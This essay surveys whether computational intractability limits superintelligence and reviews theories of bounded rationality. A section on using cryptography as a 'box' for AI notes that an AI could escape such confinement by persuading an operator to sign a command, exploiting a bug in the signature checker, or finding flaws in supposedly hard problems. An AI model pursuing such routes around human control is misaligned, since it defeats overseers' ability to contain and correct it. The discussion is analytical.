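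This argument assumes that partial success gives no hint about where to look next. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords of 20 letters. But if a computer revealed which letters of each guess were correct, someone could work out the password in 26 guesses by trying all a's, then all b's, and so on. Engineers train neural networks with similar feedback, since at each step they can calculate which small changes to the network would reduce its errors. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, and that progress comes from making the search more efficient. Engineers also don't need the highest-scoring program, only a good one.

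*10 quick takes about AGI*, an online forum post, treats evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty of creating general intelligence. It argues that the algorithms can't be too complicated, because random mutation and selection produced a general reasoner that fits inside a skull and runs on about 10 watts. A commenter objects that evolution had an unimaginable amount of physical "compute". The post's author replies that a few billion years of wasteful trial and error on one planet is not so vast, and that most of the important steps towards human intelligence probably happened in only the last few million years.

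The luck hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the intelligence of other animals. Octopuses and crows evolved fairly high intelligence independently, so the lucky step would probably have to come late, perhaps between apes and humans. But trained networks now write proofs and computer programs, which no ape can do, and engineers built them without copying the brain in detail.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, made a more moderate argument about design, which Gwern Branwen quotes and criticises in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam supposes that the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70% of the AI's own intelligence. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Naam's calculation also holds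 the amount of work fixed. Under his assumption, doubling intelligence takes four times as much work, which is a large increase but possible for an agent that can obtain more computers.

### A proof about learning human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, try to prove that engineers can't create human-like intelligence by machine learning. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. They then imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and who has perfect data on human behaviour. Each data point is a pair (s, b), in which s describes a situation and b is something a person might do in it. The pairs come from a distribution D.

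Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, such that

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people might show in situation s, so a random guess succeeds with probability |B_s| / |B|. Each situation is described in n bits. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

This is a very low standard. If there are two possible behaviours and one of them is human, guessing succeeds 50% of the time. With 100-bit situations and d = 2, a program that is right 50.01% of the time is good enough. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

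van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem. It states that no polynomial-time method can meet even this standard. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver receives random strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. The solver knows in advance that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard to work out which.

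A learning method that met Ingenia's standard could solve this problem. We would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method many times, and test each resulting program on new samples. If any program clearly did better than chance, the labels must be predictable. So if randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems, no such learning method exists.

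From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They add that building a mind piece by piece won't help. If engineers could efficiently make the pieces and put them together, they would have an efficient method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the description of Ingenia's task uses D for the distribution of human behaviour, while the proof uses it for any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. It does not show whether the distribution of human behaviour can be learned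 efficiently.

Encryption can make a distribution unlearnable. Suppose each example is a string labelled with one bit of its encryption under a secret key. A short program that contains the key can predict every label, but anyone who learned to predict the labels from examples alone would have found a weakness in the cipher. Nobody has shown that people's responses to situations have a similar structure.

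Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much, because nothing in the proof depends on what the situations and behaviours are. The same reasoning would imply that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset on which neural networks have done well since 2012, or even to separate dark images from bright ones, which takes only an average and a comparison. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete, even though an algorithm can solve the formula quickly if every clause has only two terms.

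van Rooij and colleagues claim that their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty, because Ingenia has perfect data and real engineers don't. But Ingenia's method also has to work on every distribution, which real engineers don't need. Guerzhoy argues that the idealised problem is therefore easier in some ways and harder in others, so it provides no lower bound.

A defender might repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow algorithms, so some of the situations in D could ask a person to encrypt a message by hand, which would bring the unlearnable distributions back in. Guerzhoy replies that people can do little of this in their heads. The learning problem may become easy if the data include what they write on paper or the code for the algorithm. If a secret key is left out of the data, learning is impossible, but for an uninteresting reason.

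A successful proof would also need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to account for inductive biases, meaning a learning method's built-in tendency towards certain kinds of pattern. Convolutional networks, for example, learn well from photographs because their structure suits natural images. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

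Language models are evidence that much of human behaviour can feasibly be learned. If the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues applied to human language, no feasible method could do noticeably better than chance at continuing a text as a person might. Existing models do far better than chance, and they usually predict the next word more accurately when they have more of the preceding text. Van Rooij and colleagues explicitly extend their argument to single capacities such as language and perception, so it would not be enough for a defender to reply that language is only a small part of behaviour.

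Their theorem also concerns imitation. A machine could be generally intelligent without behaving like a person, just as chess programs win with moves that grandmasters wouldn't consider. Even a valid proof that engineers can't learn to reproduce human behaviour wouldn't rule this out.

### Hard instances and ordinary ones

Guerzhoy's point about particular formulas applies to the whole argument. An agent faces only some instances of an NP-hard problem, so the difficulty of those instances matters. Complexity theorists study this as average-case hardness. A problem is hard on average, for a given way of generating instances, if every polynomial-time algorithm fails on a substantial share of them.

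How hard a problem's instances typically are can depend on how they are generated. Half of all large random whole numbers are even, so they have 2 as an obvious factor. But if a number is the product of two large random primes, no publicly known method for ordinary computers can factor it in a reasonable time. The difficulty of random 3-SAT formulas similarly depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. Good solvers easily handle formulas with three clauses per variable, while the hardest have about 4.27, the ratio at which formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable.

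Even if P ≠ NP, typical instances of NP-complete problems might still be easy. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described a hypothetical world, which he called Heuristica, where P ≠ NP but every NP problem is easy on average, for any efficient way of generating instances. Hard instances exist there, but finding one takes about as long as solving it. Nobody has proved that we don't live in Heuristica. The argument from intractability therefore needs the further premise that the problems an intelligent agent meets are hard, which worst-case theorems can't establish.

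Gwern thinks this premise is false, and gives examples of very large problems that computers have solved or nearly solved. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. In 2012 the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen reported that his planning program had solved a satellite-scheduling problem in 14.5 seconds, after translating it into a satisfiability problem with about 20 million variables. The program never had to undo a choice, so the problem was evidently easy despite its size.

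Approximation helped with the world tour only because distances on a real map have a helpful structure. Going directly from one place to another is never longer than going through a third. A method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 uses this fact to guarantee a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. If the distances between cities can be arbitrary numbers, it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour within any fixed factor of the shortest. Approximate Bayesian inference also works because its inputs have a helpful structure.

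An agent can also avoid a hard problem. In one of Gwern's examples, a warehouse robot that is bad at recognising its surroundings follows barcodes on the floor. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point about plans in general. It accepts that exact utility maximisation is intractable, but argues that this has little bearing on what AI can do, because an agent may find a way to reach its goal without solving the intractable part.

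One reply to the post is that approximations introduce errors that accumulate. If each of 50 steps in a plan has a 98% chance of working, the whole plan works only 36% of the time. This is a serious problem for an agent that has to commit to the plan in advance, but it matters much less if the agent can see the result of each step and try again when one fails.

Some useful problems are hard. Chemists still can't solve the exact quantum equations for large molecules, and their approximations are sometimes wrong. Whether an intractable problem limits an agent has to be worked out case by case.

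### Protein folding

Naam cited some important cases of protein folding as examples of exponentially difficult problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a standard simplified model, each unit of the chain is either H (repels water) or P (doesn't), and the chain lies on the points of a grid. The energy falls by 1 for each pair of H units that are neighbours on the grid but not in the chain. For example, the chain HPPH has an energy of 0 when straight and −1 when bent into a U, which makes its two ends neighbours.

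The problem is to find the shape with the lowest energy. A chain of 100 units has more than 10⁶⁶ possible shapes on a three-dimensional grid. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard, and another group proved the same for two-dimensional grids.

Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments determine them. Genewein and colleagues call AlphaFold superhuman in its one domain.

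AlphaFold's success is compatible with the theorem because the theorem covers every possible sequence of H and P, while living things use a tiny and unusual selection of sequences. A cell, like any other physical system, presumably can't solve NP-hard problems quickly. If a protein's most stable shape were extremely hard to find, the protein would be unlikely to reach it, and natural selection would tend to remove a protein that didn't fold reliably. Some proteins also don't settle into their most stable shape. The normal form of the prion protein, for instance, appears to be less stable than the clumps it forms in prion diseases, but it rarely converts by itself.

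AlphaFold also uses information that the formal problem leaves out. DeepMind trained it on the known structures of many thousands of proteins, and for each new protein it examines related sequences from other species instead of searching through shapes for the one with the lowest energy. If two distant parts of the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one has to fit a change in the other.

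Its predictions are less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and it doesn't solve the grid problem for arbitrary chains. The theorem still applies to that problem, but biologists mostly need the structures of proteins that exist.

### Limits that people and machines share

The more moderate argument, that superintelligence is capped, requires only that hard problems take increasing amounts of computation, not that they be impossible. Simple arithmetic gives it some support. Suppose a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, and a person with an ordinary computer can manage n = 50. A machine a million times faster can manage only n = 70. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power for AI, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. For this problem, a tenfold increase adds only about three to n.

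However, this calculation assumes that both sides use the same algorithm. The best published methods for 3-SAT before October 2026 took about 1.31ⁿ steps. With the computing power that brute force needs for 50 variables, such a method can handle about 128, if we ignore smaller factors in its running time. Here a better algorithm is worth far more than a computer a million times faster, and an AI that is good at finding algorithms could gain this kind of advantage. (The algorithms that refuted ETH improve the exponent further, but only for impossibly large formulas.)

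The calculation also considers only one large problem. With a thousand times more computing power, an agent can solve a thousand times as many problems of the original size. Much valuable work, such as diagnosing patients or fixing software, consists of many moderate-sized problems. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power, including speed, larger working memory and the ability to make exact copies that share what they learn. None of these advantages requires an AI to solve a larger NP-hard problem than a person can.

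A small advantage can also have large effects when agents compete. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. Neither can play perfectly, but the rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game and ignore draws, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

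In a similar observation quoted by Gwern, Scott Aaronson argues that if P ≠ NP, brains probably can't solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time any more than computers can. But he says robots would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than ours to defeat humanity, not this ability.

Gwern also points out that animals already face diminishing returns from extra neurons. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Even if each extra neuron added little, humans have still driven many other species to extinction.

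A shared limit leaves a superintelligence little room to outperform people where they are already close to the best possible result. Helsgaun's tour of Sweden was at most a hundredth of one percent too long, so no superintelligence could have shortened it by more than that. No player, however intelligent, can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses. But a hardness theorem compares an algorithm with perfect performance on every instance, and doesn't measure how close people come to that. In drug design or politics, they may be very far from it.

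Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. It would be limited by computational complexity, the speed of light, and the time that experiments take. They add that such limits make it hard to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular task, such as curing ageing. Nobody has calculated where the limits lie for any task of that kind.

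### Cryptography as a box for AI

Adams (2026), a software engineer who worked on AI at Facebook, finds the limits reassuring. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that fears of superintelligence rest on a word with no technical definition, whereas hardness is technically defined and applies to any computer program, however clever. He suggests using hard problems as "boxes that no intelligence can escape", as cryptographers do when they design systems that an attacker can break only by solving a hard problem. He also expects natural hard problems to confine AIs even without deliberate boxes.

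Cryptography is a better case for this view than protein folding, because cryptographers choose the problem instances. In RSA, a widely used system, a computer picks two large random primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Multiplying the primes takes a fraction of a second, but an attacker who wants to recover them must factor a number that the designers meant to be as hard to factor as possible.

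But P ≠ NP is not enough to make such a system secure. The problem has to be hard on almost every instance the system generates, and in Heuristica it would not be. Factoring is also not known to be NP-hard, so it might be easy even if P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved RSA or any other practical public-key system secure without assuming that some problem is hard. People trust these systems largely because experts have tried for decades to break them and failed.

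Adams wrote in April 2026 that serious people mostly don't worry that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were always there. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, and the Financial Times reported that RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, is not broken.

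Three days earlier, US security agencies had called for rapid upgrades to digital infrastructure, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, by mid-2027.

The announcement doesn't contradict any theorem in complexity theory, and the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. But it shows that a problem can turn out to be easier than experts thought, even after they have failed to solve it for years. A box that relies on such a problem to contain an AI is secure only if the problem is as hard as conjectured. If it isn't, an AI that is better than people at mathematics is the kind most likely to find the flaw.

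Several of the new standards depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that, for certain lattice problems, an algorithm that solves random instances could also solve the worst case of a related problem. Cryptographers can therefore rely on random instances being hard if the related problem is hard in the worst case, but its worst-case hardness is also a conjecture.

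At least one kind of encryption is provably unbreakable. In a one-time pad, the sender combines each bit of a message with a secret random bit that is used only once. Every message of the same length is then equally consistent with what an eavesdropper sees, so no amount of intelligence or computing power would help the eavesdropper work out which one was sent. But the key, made up of these random bits, has to be as long as the message, and the sender has to get it to the recipient in secret.

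An unbreakable cipher doesn't protect data from an attacker who can get the data or the key another way. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency usually didn't need to break ciphers. As Gwern recounts, it intercepted computers in the post to add hidden hardware, tapped cables that carried unencrypted data, and obtained keys by legal orders or theft. *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that some ciphers will defeat even a superintelligence, but doubts that this will limit it much in practice.

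The same problem applies to Adams's boxes. Suppose engineers build a laboratory whose machines obey only commands with a valid digital signature, and the AI doesn't have the key. If the signature scheme is secure, the AI can't forge a command. It could still persuade an operator to sign one, or find a bug in the software that checks the signatures.

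## Standards of rationality for agents with limited computation

If no agent can meet the ideal, an agent is not irrational merely for falling short of it. Psychologists have found many ways people depart from Bayes' rule and expected utility theory, and often treat these as errors. The essay in Edge suggests that the standard may be at fault rather than the people, who act intelligently in many domains. A better standard would have to account for the time and computation that thinking takes.

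### Satisficing and type II rationality

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that agents with limited time *satisfice*. A satisficing agent sets an aspiration level, looks at options until one meets it, and stops.

Suppose a tenant looking for a flat takes the first one that meets her aspiration level. Each flat is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points to her, and each viewing takes time and effort worth 2 points. Her best aspiration level is 80. She then views five flats on average and ends up with one worth about 90, which leaves 80 points after subtracting 10 for the viewings. An aspiration level of 50 would leave her with 71 points, and a level of 95 with only 57.5, because she would view 20 flats on average.

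Russell and Subramanian note that researchers worked out the best aspiration level, meaning how good an option must be for the agent to accept it, for certain problems, but kept the rest of the agent's design fixed. A tenant looking for a flat, for example, might do better with a different search method, such as rejecting most flats after seeing only their photographs.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good called the ideal agent's rationality type I and defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The tenant with an aspiration level of 80 fits this definition if we ignore the effort of working out that level. But the definition doesn't make clear whether the agent should optimise the deliberation behind one decision or a general method for making all its decisions.

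### Russell's four notions

Russell and Subramanian separate these possibilities by distinguishing four notions of rationality. The table applies them to a chess player with a clock.

| Notion | What the player does |
|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Plays the best move at once |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually finds the move that was best when it started thinking |
| Metalevel rationality | Before each move, does the most useful calculations that it can finish in time |
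| Bounded optimality | Runs the program that gets the best results on its computer |

A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game is calculatively rational, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. Exact inference algorithms such as variable elimination have the same weakness. Russell and Subramanian think that AI researchers have mostly aimed at calculative rationality and then looked for ways to speed up the computation, which may be a bad starting point.

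Metalevel rationality is one interpretation of Good's type II rationality. It accounts for the time an agent spends calculating which move to make, but leaves out the time spent choosing which calculations to do, which can be harder than choosing the move.

Bounded optimality avoids this by evaluating whole programs:

l_opt = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments, each with a probability. V is the expected utility of everything that happens when the machine runs the program. A chess program that takes too long to choose its moves loses games, which lowers its V. The ideal agent uses the best possible mapping from observations to actions, even if no program on M could carry it out in time.

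A bounded-optimal program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with eight megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits, which can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. At least one of these has the best expected results in chess tournaments, although nobody knows which. Such a program may still play a bad move in a position that another program would handle well, because it only has to have the best expected results overall.

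### Sorting letters

Russell and Subramanian constructed provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple machine that sorts post. A neural network reads the postcode on each letter, and the machine sends the letter to a bin. Slower networks are more accurate, but the machine must act on the best answer it has when the next letter arrives.

If the machine knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, it should run only the most accurate network that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second costs a fixed amount c, it should run the network with the highest value of

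q − c × t

where q is the network's accuracy and t its running time.

When the deadline is unpredictable, it is worth running several networks in turn. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds. A fast network takes two seconds and is right 60% of the time, while a slow one takes six seconds and is right 90% of the time. Alone, the fast network sorts 0.8 × 60% = 48% of letters correctly, and the slow one 0.4 × 90% = 36%. If the machine runs the fast network and then the slow one, it has only the fast answer between seconds two and eight and the slow answer after that, so it sorts 0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 54% correctly.

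In the simulation, the designer could choose from 40 networks with running times of 1 to 40 seconds, or have the machine reject a letter immediately. When letters arrived at an average of six a minute, the best sequence of networks achieved about 7% more utility than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

These agents are very simple, since each letter is a separate problem and the designer knows how accurate each network is. Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a wider choice of programs.

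### Optimal up to a constant factor

Strict bounded optimality also depends on small details of the machine, because a slightly faster chip could change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there is a constant k such that, in every sufficiently complex class of environments,

worst-case value of l on kM ≥ worst-case value of l′ on M, for every program l′

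Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M. Complexity theorists ignore constant factors in running time for similar reasons.

This standard lets a single program handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight, sixteen and so on. Suppose the deadline turns out to be ten seconds. The first five programs take at most 31 seconds on the original machine, so they finish in under eight on a machine four times as fast. The agent therefore has the answer from the 16-second program, which is at least as good on average as anything the original machine could have produced in ten seconds. The same argument works for other deadlines, so k = 4 is enough if each program is optimal for its deadline. With a much larger k, the guarantee would have little practical value.

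### The value of one more computation

An agent that can choose when to act has to compare the benefit of more thinking with the cost of delay. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented in 1987, divides the value of a computation into two parts. One is the expected improvement in the decision. The other is the cost of the computation itself, which includes delay and, for a medical program, the doctor's difficulty in understanding its advice. In the simplest case,

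net value of a computation = expected gain in the decision − cost of delay

Suppose the doctor's software has roughly estimated that a patient has a 15% chance of disease. With the utilities used earlier, treatment is worth 88.5 and doing nothing is worth 85. A longer calculation would give the exact posterior, which she thinks is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. She should do nothing if it is 5%, which is worth 95, and treat if it is 25%, which is worth 87.5. The average is 91.25, which is 2.75 points better than treating now. If each minute of delay lowers the utility by half a point, she should run the calculation if it takes less than five and a half minutes.

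Now suppose the exact posterior will be either 13% or 17%. Both are above her threshold of one in nine (about 11%), so she would treat the patient either way. The calculation would make her beliefs more accurate, but it has no value for this decision.

Evaluating computations one at a time can be a mistake. Suppose the estimate is 20%, and each minute of calculation moves it up or down by five percentage points with equal probability. After one minute she would still treat, whatever the result, so the minute seems worthless. But after two minutes there is a one in four chance that the estimate will be 10%, in which case doing nothing is better by one point. Two minutes are therefore worth 0.25 points, and she should spend them if each minute takes away only 0.1 points. An agent that considers only the next minute would never start, and to avoid such mistakes it would have to plan whole sequences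 of computations, which can be as hard as the planning problems discussed earlier.

### Deciding how long to decide

The doctor also needed time to work out that the longer calculation was worth 2.75 points. One could ask whether she should first have decided if working that out was worth the time, and so on without end.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, state the problem formally. Let U(π) be the utility of a policy π, and C(π) the cost of evaluating it. An agent that takes this cost into account maximises

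U′(π) = U(π) − C(π)

But maximising U′ exactly is another problem for an ideal agent, and solving it takes computation that C does not count. Subtracting a penalty for that computation creates a third problem, and each new problem is typically harder than the one before.

Russell and Subramanian propose optimising the agent's program. A program can contain a fixed rule, such as "never calculate for more than two minutes", which the agent can follow without having to justify it to itself. The time spent applying the rule counts towards the program's score like any other time.

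Ortega and colleagues suggest that the agent can simply try to maximise U, without reasoning about its costs, and keep improving its answer until something interrupts it. An outside observer can then describe its choice as maximising U − C, for some cost C that the agent never knew. This works for an agent that can't control when it must stop, but it doesn't help the doctor, who has to choose when to stop.

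MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, faces the same regress in a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. He sets it aside by assuming that whoever compares the possible methods has unlimited computing power. He admits the assumption is false but thinks a model without it would be much more complicated.

In practice, the regress is often harmless. If an agent needs one second to decide whether to run a five-minute calculation, it loses very little by not checking whether that second was worth using. This is a reason to use a rule that takes little computation, but it doesn't show which such rule is best.

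### Charging for information

Ortega and colleagues develop a theory in which the agent pays for the information it uses to make a choice. Q(x) is the probability that it would choose option x without deliberating, and P(x) is the probability after deliberation. The agent's aim is to maximise

F(P) = sum over x of P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × sum over x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier in variational inference, and here it measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its initial habits. The number α determines how cheap information is. The solution is

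P(x) = Q(x) × e^(αU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = 0 the agent follows its habits, and as α grows it approaches the ideal agent.

Suppose α is 1 and a commuter has two routes to work, worth 1 and 0, which she would choose between at random if she didn't deliberate. Without deliberation, she gets 0.5 on average. If she deliberates until she is sure to take the better route, she gets 1 minus a penalty of log 2 (about 0.69), or 0.31. The best policy is to take the better route 73% of the time, which gives her about 0.62 after the penalty. If α were 5, the best policy would be to take it more than 99% of the time.

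This choice rule can be carried out by a form of satisficing. The agent draws an option at random from Q and accepts it with probability

e^(α(U(x) − U*))

where U* is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the option, it draws another. In one of the paper's examples there are a million policies, whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. With α = 10, the formulas imply that the agent examines only about 19 policies on average and ends up with a utility of about 0.89. It would still examine about 19 if there were a billion policies with utilities spread in the same way.

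Random sampling is efficient only when good options are fairly common. If only one of 2³⁰⁰ assignments satisfies a formula, an agent that samples at random will either settle for an assignment that fails or almost never finish.

The theory's measure of cost is also debatable. If a fraction p of the options are acceptable, a random search takes 1/p draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the costs of a search's stages to add up to its total cost, and derive that cost must be proportional to log(1/p). A search that averages a million draws therefore has only twice the cost of one that averages a thousand. This makes sense if cost means the number of bits needed to specify a choice, but it greatly understates how much longer the larger search takes if each draw takes time.

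### Halpern's model of costly computation

Halpern and colleagues charge for computation more directly. The agent chooses a program M, and its expected utility is

EU(M) = sum over s and t of Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, output of M, cost of M)

Here t is the input and s is the state of the world. The cost can be the running time, the memory used, the size of the program or the difficulty of thinking of it.

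In one example, an agent must determine whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. Halpern and colleagues expect many people without a computer to pass on all but the simplest numbers. Yet if the number is random, a program that always answers "not prime" would earn about $925 on average, since fewer than 4% of such numbers are prime. A perfect test would add only about $75 to that average, so it is worth running only if it costs less than that.

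The model can explain some apparent biases. Suppose an agent has to guess a hidden bit from a series of signals, each of which is right 70% of the time. One signal gives it a 70% chance of guessing correctly, the majority of three gives 78.4%, and the majority of five gives 83.7%. If the agent gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 0.03 for each signal it reads, and must decide in advance how many to read, it does best by reading three. It then ignores all later evidence, which looks like a bias towards first impressions.

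The model also gives a value to information that standard decision theory treats as worthless. Suppose a secret worth $1 million is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the secret. But if each combination takes a second to try, knowing those digits reduces the longest possible search from about 35,000 years to 12 days.

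Halpern's agent still chooses the program with the highest expected utility. The model doesn't count the computation needed to make this choice unless its designer includes it in the computation counted for each program, so the regress of deciding how to decide remains.

### Logical omniscience

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that many attempts to axiomatise bounded rationality have agents assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations. For example, an agent that hasn't tested 91 might give it some chance of being prime, although 91 is 7 × 13. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, so Halpern and colleagues include "impossible" states in which false mathematical statements are true.

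In probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the statement is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. In general, such an agent must already know every logical consequence of what it believes, a requirement known as *logical omniscience*.

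An agent is uncertain about a coin toss because it lacks evidence, but it is uncertain about an uncalculated digit of pi only because it hasn't done the calculation. The agent can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after seeing the coin, but the rule doesn't cover how those beliefs should change when the agent thinks for longer.

It is also hard to define a good guess about a single mathematical question. MacFie points out that the best answer is always the truth, and that some program simply prints it. He therefore compares methods over many questions, within a fixed limit on computation. Scoring each method on its worst question doesn't work, because a method that can't solve the problem exactly then does best by always answering 50%. MacFie instead uses the average score over questions drawn from some distribution, which makes his standard a form of bounded optimality for beliefs.

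### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means the agent gives it a probability of 70%. Each day, a slow process proves more theorems, the agent sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can exploit the market.

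A logical inductor can have incoherent beliefs as long as no efficient trader can keep profiting from them. This standard rests on a weaker version of the argument, illustrated earlier by the three treaty tickets, that incoherent beliefs let someone make money from the forecaster.

Many good properties follow. The price of each statement must eventually settle. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60, and repeat forever while never risking more than 40 cents. Similarly, if there is no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, the agent learns to give each about a 10% probability of being a 7. It can also learn that a program's outputs always follow some pattern long before it could run the program. In the limit, its beliefs are fully coherent.

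Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. On each day n, their algorithm combines the first n traders on a list into one large trader and limits how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true, so the large trader's total gain over all days stays below $1. Such prices exist because traders must respond smoothly to price changes, so between a price at which they buy and one at which they sell, there is a price at which they do neither.

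The search is extremely slow. To check one list of prices for 100 statements, the algorithm goes through up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false, and it may have to check many lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Even with a faster construction, the agent would not know when to trust its beliefs. No computable function can give, for every provable statement and every confidence level (99 cents, say), a day after which the statement's price stays above that level. A program could use such a function to decide which statements are provable, which is impossible in general. The guarantees also don't apply to any particular day, since the prices on the first million days could be nonsense without violating the criterion. According to *ARCHES*, the theory gives neither upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do nor usable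 estimates of how much computation a task needs.

### Bounded inductive rationality

A logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed 0.6 and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under Bayesian decision theory, it should calculate the digit, which is probably infeasible. If the agent can't predict the digit better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

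Their agent faces a long series of such decisions. It considers many hypotheses, each of which is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, the rewards it expects are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent keeps testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if its total shortfall in those tests grows without limit.

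An auction can produce such an agent. To compete for control of each decision, a hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 to bet on digits of π loses about 0.4 on average each time it wins the auction, and soon runs out of money. One that bids 0.6 and takes the certain 0.6 breaks even, so it can keep winning. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even a failed hypothesis eventually gets another chance.

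Such an agent learns to do at least as well, on average, as any option with a guaranteed payoff that it can efficiently identify. It also avoids a paradox that arises for an omniscient agent. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would also know its own choice, and would then prefer the other option. The auction agent learns to choose the first option.

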